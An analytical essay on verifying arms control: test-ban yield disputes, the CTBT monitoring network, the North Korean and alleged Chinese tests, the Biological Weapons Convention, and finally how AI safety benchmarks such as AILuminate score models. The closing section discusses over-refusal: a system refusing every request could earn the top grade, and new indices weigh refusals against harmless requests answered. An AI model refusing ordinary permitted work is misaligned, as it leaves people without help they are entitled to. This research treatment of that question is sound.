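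Accounts differ on why the government chose such a low figure. Evernden and Marsh write that it never gave its reasons. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the choice to a scientific panel advising the Air Force, which accepted that a correction was needed but recommended about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This caution is defensible if everyone who uses the resulting estimates knows how often they will wrongly indicate a violation.

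### "Likely" violations

Air Force analysts began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect, and the Carter administration protested privately. From 1981 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Outside government, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as established.

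The accusations also rested on a marked increase in the size of the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviet Union had been testing right up to 150 kilotons before then, the later tests must have exceeded the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. The choice of correction for bias did not settle every case either. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests after 1978. A calculation reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, which used 0.35 and combined P waves with surface waves where it could, gave an average of 149.7 kilotons for the six largest.

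Statistical studies of the whole series of tests were more informative than arguments about single explosions. About ten of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, though the exact number depended on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. If a country tests right at a limit, measurement error will put roughly half of those tests slightly over it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet Union, concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

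### What a factor of two means

Officials described the remaining random error as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300, twice the legal limit.

A single 300-kiloton test could read as 150 kilotons or below, but a government planning to cheat cannot choose whether the estimate comes out too low or too high. Van der Vink and Paine point out that such a test has less than one chance in 40 of reading as 150 or below, and the same chance of reading above 600.

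If the United States had corrected fully for geology and called a test a violation only when it measured above 300 kilotons, it would have wrongly flagged a permitted 150-kiloton test one time in 40. It would have caught a 200-kiloton test only about one time in eight, but over ten such tests the chance of at least one alarm would have been 74%. If the measurement error shrank to a factor of 1.3, the United States could lower the threshold to 195 kilotons with no more false alarms per test, and it would catch a single 200-kiloton test more than half the time.

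The Reagan administration, by contrast, treated its inability to measure Soviet compliance well as evidence of a likely violation. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a congressional committee that the United States wanted to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating", he said.

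### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with a method called CORRTEX, which works at the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers who know the properties of the rock can calculate the yield from the speed.

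*Test ban compliance*, in *Science*, set out the case for change, which was that remote seismology was not accurate enough to verify the treaty. CORRTEX had problems too. At the depth of a large test, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The result also depends on which few milliseconds of data the analyst uses. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, estimates ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons over a broad stretch of data, and settled near 60 only when analysts knew from experience which part to use.

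In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its main test site. The United States exploded a device called Kearsarge in Nevada on August 17, 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present, and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk on September 14 with Americans present. Both teams measured the explosions with cables in the ground, and distant seismic stations recorded them too.

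The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured Kearsarge at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers measured it at 140, the yield the Americans had planned, using the remote method American officials had dismissed. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the limit. The department was probably right, since a 140-kiloton explosion can easily be measured as 160 when the error is 30%. But American officials had refused to make the same allowance for Soviet tests. A later analysis of distant recordings put the Semipalatinsk explosion at about 112 kilotons.

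The table gives the 95% error of each method for large explosions, as reported by the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Method | What it requires | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone | Stations abroad | 2 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave | Stations abroad | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave, calibrated | A few Soviet tests of known yield | 1.3 |
| CORRTEX | Foreign staff and a second hole at each test | 1.3 |
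| Chemical analysis of the debris | Samples from the explosion | 1.1 |

A few calibration explosions would therefore have made distant seismology about as good as CORRTEX, with far less intrusion. The original treaty had provided for calibration by requiring each side, on ratification, to hand over the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct area. But the Senate would not ratify the treaty because senators doubted that yields could be measured, so the data that would have improved the measurements did not arrive until June 1988. Many experts also doubted the value of yields that the United States could not check independently. The joint experiment met that objection by letting Americans measure a Soviet yield themselves.

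Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was largely a delaying tactic. CORRTEX is useless against a secret test because the testing country must let foreigners drill beside the explosion, so work on it did not help verify a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw this limitation as an advantage. The United States also passed up chances to collect better data. In 1979 it offered to set up a seismic station in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government accepted a few months later. By then the United States had decided it could not supply the equipment, because of the controls on technology exports that followed the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, placed three stations around Semipalatinsk, but the White House rejected a plan for 12 official ones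 while complaining that seismologists had no hard data.

Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so these sources are less independent of each other than they look. Evernden, a government seismologist, independently reached the same view of the bias.

In June 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that combined the rival methods. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield on site with cables and record the explosion at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons it could send inspectors to examine the rock. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on December 11. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on October 24, so the United States never measured a Soviet explosion under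 these procedures, which it had demanded for most of a decade.

### A network before a treaty

Seismologists had meanwhile been designing a system to monitor a complete test ban, although no such ban existed yet. They worked in the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed and which began meeting in Geneva in 1976 under the body that later became the Conference on Disarmament. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries, and they tried out their designs on real earthquakes.

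In the first full trial in 1984, scientists from 37 countries exchanged brief measurements, such as the arrival time and size of each wave, over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. A second trial in 1991 added complete recordings, which let other scientists check the measurements. The third began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the ban, and sent data from stations around the world to a prototype data centre in Virginia.

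American and Soviet scientists had split along national lines in 1959 over which readings to include. The Group avoided that kind of quarrel by limiting what the system would do. It would detect events, locate them and send everyone the same data, but each government would decide whether an event was a bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 kept this arrangement, with an international organisation responsible for monitoring and governments for verification. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, notes that the treaty leaves the final judgement on any event to its member states and makes no provision for calculating yields.

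### Zero

When the negotiations began, several nuclear powers wanted to exempt very small explosions but could not agree on how small. The United States favoured a limit equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT, Russia about ten tonnes, and France a hundred tonnes or more. In August 1995 France and then the United States backed a ban with no exemption, and the other nuclear powers eventually accepted it.

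A threshold of zero has two practical advantages. No country has to accept a larger allowance for a rival than it wanted. And because any nuclear explosion is illegal, no one has to convert a seismic magnitude into a yield to find a breach, which avoids the Nevada problem.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a nuclear explosion. The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but defines neither term. The nuclear powers share an understanding based on the chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium but the reaction dies away. If the reaction grows, the experiment is supercritical. The VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, explains that supercritical experiments, sometimes called hydronuclear tests, release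 energy and so violate the ban even when the release is tiny. Zero yield therefore means no self-sustaining chain reaction, though some nuclear energy may still be released.

No distant instrument can reliably detect whether an experiment crosses that line. A supercritical experiment can release less nuclear energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off, and it can take place inside a steel vessel underground. From abroad it would look much like a permitted subcritical experiment. American laboratories secretly ran hydronuclear experiments during the testing halt of 1958 to 1961, on the view that they were too small to count as tests.

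The treaty's International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 were certified by February 2026. Besides seismometers, it uses underwater microphones, sensors for very low-frequency sound in the air, and detectors for radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs it, the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and smaller ones in some regions. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, including those too small for the network to identify reliably worldwide.

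In 1996 negotiators banned a class of experiments that they knew they could not detect, which is the clearest evidence so far against the claim that negotiators leave out whatever they cannot observe. The Office of Technology Assessment had already written in 1988 that seismic monitoring would always have some lower limit, and that a complete ban could still count as adequately verifiable if its advantages outweighed the significance of any tests missed below that limit. The US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999, and opponents' reasons included the difficulty of detecting small tests.

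Under the treaty, a member state can request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approve, inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. These inspections are not available until the treaty enters into force.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The network detected all six tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). The 2006 explosion was the hardest to detect because its yield was less than a kiloton and the network was only partly built, but more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded it.

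Seismology can show that an event was an explosion, but radioactive material is the direct proof that it was nuclear. About two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with it. After the 2009 test the network found no such traces, though few outside experts doubted that the test was nuclear. North Korea had announced every test, so the network's success in detecting them is weak evidence of how well it would work against a government that denied testing and tried to hide it.

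North Korea's yields remain difficult to estimate for the same reason that misled analysts in the 1970s. Nobody outside the country knows the true yield of a test there, so seismologists cannot calibrate the site. The CTBTO gave the 2017 explosion a magnitude of 6.1, which corresponds to about 140 kilotons using the Semipalatinsk constants and about 390 using the Nevada constants. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* describes research that accounted for the site's geology and estimated about 250 kilotons, at the high end of earlier estimates. The disagreement hardly matters for a complete ban, since a test of any of these sizes would violate it.

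### A small tremor near Lop Nur

Recent accusations concern explosions far smaller than North Korea's. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Moscow denied. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, US compliance reports since that year have suggested that both Russia and China are probably testing in secret. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

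On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made a much more specific charge at the Conference on Disarmament. He said that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and was hiding its activities by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in a large cavity (Michigan Public, 2026). Floyd replied the same day that the monitoring system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's reply in rejecting the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

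Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, released some evidence. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) says the station is more than 450 miles from the site, and compares the event with ten known Chinese tests there in the 1990s, which had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. The *Star Tribune* reported that in Geneva on February 23, Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signals did not resemble mining.

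In a second statement, issued on the day Yeaw first spoke, Floyd said that the system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Floyd added that both were far below the size at which the system can identify a test, and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned them earlier. The two statements are compatible, since an event too small to identify is not one that matches a nuclear test, but the first suggested innocence more strongly than the data justified.

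NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, estimated a yield equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT in its own analysis, which Osugi summarises. It could not fix the location of the events because only one station had recorded them. It also found nothing in the signals specific to explosions, so the events might have been small earthquakes. The coordinates Floyd gave are more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site and about 60 kilometres from each other, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion at the site unless the coordinates are very inaccurate.

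Extrapolated far below the yields it was fitted to, the Semipalatinsk relation gives a yield of about six tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, which is within NORSAR's range. If a cavity had weakened the signal fiftyfold, the true yield would have been about 300 tonnes. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that a large cavity might hide an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The American account is therefore physically possible, but decoupling also makes it harder to test, because the same small signal could come from almost any yield in that range.

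Other evidence has not resolved the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite imagery analysis of China's alleged 2020 nuclear test at Lop Nur*, found nothing in the images to support or disprove the charge. Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material. PISM, a Polish research institute, reports in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government had confirmed the allegation by mid-February. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had further intelligence. SWP agrees that the seismic evidence is inconclusive, but thinks Germany should take a possible violation seriously because China has offered no convincing explanation and has not answered calls for more openness. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada site.

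The public evidence does not establish that China tested a nuclear device in 2020, but it cannot rule out a test. Closer seismic stations would help with both problems, as they did at Semipalatinsk in the 1980s.

The treaty that might have allowed other states to investigate is still not in force. By February 2026, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, but it requires ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors or research programmes in the 1990s. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, and most nuclear powers have voluntarily halted testing since the 1990s. Neither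 that obligation nor the voluntary halts give anyone the right to inspect Lop Nur. If an inspection became possible, the radioactive xenon and argon that inspectors look for first would long since have decayed, because their half-lives are days or weeks. Inspectors would probably have to drill for debris without knowing its location.

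## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on April 10, 1972, has no inspectors, no inspection agency and nothing like the sensor network that came with the 1996 test ban. It banned a whole class of weapon at a time when no government could tell from outside whether another was making it. The treaty shows that negotiators sometimes ban what they cannot observe, but they did so here by leaving out verification. At about the time it signed, the Soviet Union was setting up a large new programme to make the weapons it had promised to give up.

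### A rule about purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The 1972 treaty extended the ban to making and keeping them. Under its first article, reproduced on the U.S. Department of State's page on the convention, states promise "never in any circumstances" to make or hold germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that medicine, protection or other peaceful work cannot justify. The article also bans equipment designed to spread them in war.

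The article contains no list of banned microbes and no maximum quantity, because almost everything a weapons maker needs also has a peaceful use. Vaccine manufacturers have to grow dangerous microbes, and Daley notes that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. A ban on the equipment would have shut down much of the drug industry. Defence research is also hard to distinguish from weapons research. According to Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, President Nixon's 1969 directive ended the American offensive programme but still allowed work on offensive techniques needed to design defences. The same experiment can therefore comply with the treaty or break it, depending on its purpose.

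Such a rule is hard to evade on a technicality, but it gives an inspector no measurable limit like 150 kilotons. Quantity is decisive only in extreme cases. After Nixon ordered the destruction of American stocks, the CIA secretly kept some, including 100 grams of anthrax, an amount that fits in a jar. Wampler describes the CIA's small collection of germs and toxins as capable of sickening or killing millions of people. Congressional hearings revealed it in 1975.

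A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", but the treaty provides no way to collect it. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Council, could veto an investigation of itself.

### Why governments signed anyway

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969. That November, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, and noted that only Canada had so far supported the British draft. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had given the White House studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little military use, and the president's science advisers recommended destroying the stocks. The administration also wanted to answer public criticism of the programme during the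 Vietnam War.

The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so it lost little by signing a treaty that might restrain others. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover both biological and chemical weapons, but the United States objected that many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty in March 1971. The negotiators therefore went ahead without verification on a ban on biological weapons, which the United States considered nearly useless. They postponed a ban on chemical weapons, which armed forces valued, until they could find a way to verify it. Being able to observe compliance matters most when a government would suffer badly if others cheated.

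A few governments objected to the missing controls. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none in December 1971, but France abstained, partly because it found the controls inadequate. France then banned biological weapons under its own law.

### Ferment

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the country decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a second, far more ambitious programme, which began in about 1972. Its scientists were to use genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. The work on weapons against people was code-named Ferment, and a parallel effort called Ekology targeted animals and crops. Some of the pressure for the programme came from biologists, who saw military money as a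 way to bring genetic engineering into a backward Soviet science. Much of the work took place in a civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

The first public sign of trouble was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which no foreign government had the right to investigate on site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 68 deaths, while Western experts suspected a leak from a microbiology laboratory, according to The Guardian's (2001) obituary of the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik.

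Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected during a scientific conference in 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, added details in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the treaty and ordered it to stop. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since denied that it was ever offensive. Zilinskas thinks parts of it survive, but the official records remain secret. The former Biopreparat staff who supplied most of the evidence were never cleared to know about top-level decisions.

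Seventeen years after the convention opened for signature, intelligence agencies were wrong about Soviet germ weapons by a factor of ten, whereas seismologists had argued only over whether a Soviet explosion was two or three times too large. The lack of verification also hurt countries that complied. Wampler reports that the CIA's hidden stock and the ambiguity of American defence research led Soviet officials to suspect that the United States had never ended its own weapons programme, and the United States had no accepted way to prove that it had.

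### The inspection protocol

Members of the treaty agreed in 1986 to exchange data on their biological activities. In 1991 they asked government experts to study possible checks, and in 1994 they set up a group to draft binding ones. The talks collapsed in July 2001, when President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft protocol.

The administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and feared that it would expose defensive research and confidential business information. According to the Bangor Daily News, its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, stressed the danger that foreign competitors would learn American companies' trade secrets, as well as the risk to national security. Supporters of the protocol wanted to fix one of the treaty's weakest parts, its lack of inspection. Without some right to visit, another secret programme like Biopreparat could stay hidden until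 somebody defected. Many scientists and arms-control analysts criticised the American decision, although Daley notes that governments had also been arguing over export controls.

In biology, it is consistent to complain that inspections would reveal both too little and too much. A visitor to a vaccine plant can learn a good deal about how the company makes its product, but little about what a clean fermenter held last month. The weaker part of the American case is the assumption that inspections must catch cheats reliably to be worth having. Even a modest chance of exposure at each site adds up across a programme the size of Biopreparat.

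Later American governments did not revive the protocol. *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) reported that President Obama's new strategy also avoided it. In 2022 the treaty's members created a working group that could again discuss verification and binding measures. Dando and Whitby (2024) thought the international climate made rapid progress unlikely.

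### Enough access to reassure, too much to be safe

The dispute over the protocol is an example of a general problem that *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes. Inspectors who check whether a state is complying also see things that would help their own government in a war. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states seldom limit their weapons, because a state can always prove its good faith by allowing inspections.

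Their model has two states. One may secretly arm, while the other watches and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or an attack. A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and the watching state can use that saving to reward restraint. With future gains converted to present value, the arming state will keep the deal if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the deal, G is the owner's gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, which includes losses from successful attempts because those also become known. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

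Suppose that p is 0.2, k is 1 and S is 10. If the weapon is worth 40 to its owner, the right side is 7, and the deal holds only if d is at least 0.625. If the weapon is worth 10, the right side falls to 1. The left side is 2 even with no detection, so the deal holds without monitoring.

When a state's own spies and satellites cannot detect cheating reliably enough, the other side has to open its territory to inspectors. A deal then also requires that the inspecting state prefer it to exploiting what it has learned. Access must therefore be high enough to reassure the inspecting state and low enough to keep the inspected state safe. If no level of access does both, no inspection arrangement works. In the model, a deal would always be possible without this conflict between transparency and security, however great the temptation to cheat.

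Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

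Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how poorly armed Britain was. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The United States and the Soviet Union settled for narrower access, including the use of a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

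The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the conflict between transparency and security may not have caused all of that spending. Unlike Coe and Vaynman, Gallagher attributes the failure of test-ban talks to domestic opponents who raise the standard of proof. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents have that power only because the other side will not accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes her book on how leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible.

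Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, which fits their model only in part. American officials put a low value on biological weapons, so they could accept a deal without monitoring. Soviet leaders expected much from genetic engineering and evidently valued the weapons highly, and the model correctly implies that they would cheat. But it also implies that the United States would have foreseen this and refused to sign, because it assumes that each side knows how much the other values the weapons, which was not true in 1972.

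### Silos, fermenters and data centres

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe explain why the conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. They argue that inspectors need more access when military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use, and that they will see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely built into the economy and the armed forces.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Spread through industry and armed forces |
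|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easy | Narrow |
| Fermenters | Hard | Wide |
| AI data centres | Disputed | Wide |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in underground silos and its space rockets stood on large, well-known pads, and the superpowers agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change mainly to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles and space rockets had come to look different. Both changes helped, and their effects are hard to separate.

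Modern biotechnology falls in the opposite corner, where Vaynman and Volpe found that almost every attempt at arms control had failed. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only exception, and they count it as support for their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. That is a reasonable judgement of the treaty's quality, but their theory is about whether states reach agreements, so a signed agreement should count at least partly against it.

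They expect AI to fall into the same category as biotechnology, because a military system's purpose is hidden in its code and AI is spreading into everything. Daley considers computing hardware harder to verify than missile silos but easier than fermenters. A large cluster of chips is conspicuous because it needs so much power and cooling, but the same cluster can serve a commercial product one week and an intelligence agency the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful that chips and attached devices could eventually confirm compliance while protecting secrets, though it acknowledges that much of the technology does not yet exist or has not faced serious attack.

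Part of this disagreement is about what an inspector would have to find out. A data centre is much easier to find than a germ laboratory, but its purpose is no easier to determine from outside. A rule limiting computation could take advantage of how easy data centres are to find, and would depend little on knowing their purpose. A rule against training a model for hostile purposes would have the same weakness as the 1972 treaty.

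### What a norm can do alone

Defenders of unverified bans reply that a clear prohibition can restrain governments even when nobody checks compliance. The best-known example, the destruction of the American arsenal, is weak evidence for this because Nixon ordered it before the treaty existed. The treaty made that choice harder to reverse. It also obliges each member to prevent violations on its own territory, and police and courts can help do this without foreign inspectors.

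The Soviet case shows that the norm could not stop a determined government, but it did force that government to hide its work. Yeltsin could call the programme a violation because a rule existed, and Putin's officials deny it rather than defend it. Secrecy also makes things harder for the violator, which has to keep thousands of employees quiet. Pasechnik said that for a long time he did not know his work broke the treaty, and that he repeatedly tried to move some of the research to civilian purposes before he defected.

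Nobody can say how many other governments the ban has restrained, since a country that never started a programme looks much like one that has hidden it well. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies this hard to inspect, states may do better to regulate visible behaviour than possession, as the Geneva Protocol did by banning only use. But a breach of such a rule is visible only after someone has used the weapon.

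## What public AI safety benchmarks measure

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty stated its limit in kilotons, a unit that meant the same at American and Soviet test sites, and seismologists could check their readings against explosions of known yield. A score on a public safety benchmark is the closest thing AI has to such a reading. One of the largest of these benchmarks is AILuminate, from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) presents version 1.0 as a first step towards a global standard. The benchmark gives each AI system a single grade, which people without technical training can use to decide whether to release, buy or permit the system.

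### From 12,000 prompts to one grade

Testers send a system thousands of prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted answers, and count how many it gives. The prompts cover 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons capable of mass killing. Another five are defamation, hate, nonviolent crime, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, so testers may leave them out.

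A written standard defines a violation for each hazard. A system may describe chemical weapons, for example, but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" making them. Some rules are crude. Medical and legal advice passes only if it carries a disclaimer, and graders ignore whether the advice is correct.

Three contractors supplied 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. The official half is a held-out test, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass it. The prompts imitate naive users, who ask directly, and slightly more sophisticated users, who might claim to be safety researchers. They do not imitate expert attackers, and every conversation ends after one answer.

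Having people read all the answers would be slow and hard to repeat consistently, so a panel of AI models grades them. MLCommons trained some of these graders on answers that three people had labelled by majority vote. It keeps secret how it combines the graders' verdicts. It designed the panel to miss as few bad answers as possible, so the panel marks many acceptable answers as bad.

A system's score, S, is the percentage of its answers that the panel marks as violations. MLCommons then divides S by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S*:

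S* = S ÷ S(reference)

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download, and uses the worse of their two scores.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems, all from 2024. No system received the top grade, Excellent. Four received Very Good, including two of Anthropic's Claude models and Gemma 2, a small Google model. Eight received Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, two received Fair and one received Poor. The largest model from the French company Mistral rose from Fair to Good when it ran with a filter on its answers, so the grade describes the whole product and may not hold for the model alone.

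### Good compared with what

Most of the grades are relative, so "Good" doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of harmful answers. A system can be graded Good with up to one and a half times the violation rate of a reference based on two other systems. A test-ban treaty written this way would have limited each country's tests to a multiple of its neighbours' tests. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later test, a system is Good if between 7.7% and 23.1% of its answers are violations. The cut-offs were far looser in a Chinese-language trial, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*. The reference gave violating answers to about 60% of the prompts about mass-casualty weapons, so a system could do so for 89% of them and still be Good on that hazard. The trial was a practice run, and overcautious graders may have inflated these figures.

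When systems are graded relative to a reference, the graders' mistakes partly cancel in the ratio because they affect the reference too. A relative grade also gives regulators a sign of what developers can already achieve, which Duan wanted from benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone.

A more basic problem is that AILuminate counts only violations, so a system that refused every request would be rated Excellent even though it would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that tries to correct for this. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

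The choice of that weight can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, by 95 to 84.5. If refusals carry 90% of the weight, the first scores higher, by 96.1 to 95. The index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

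### Safety scores that follow general ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property in its name. Seismologists could compare magnitudes with the known yields of explosions, but nobody has a model of known safety for calibrating a benchmark. Researchers can still compare benchmarks with one another.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score captured 71% of the variation in the test results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means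 one reverses the other.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite trick wording | −31.4% |
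| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

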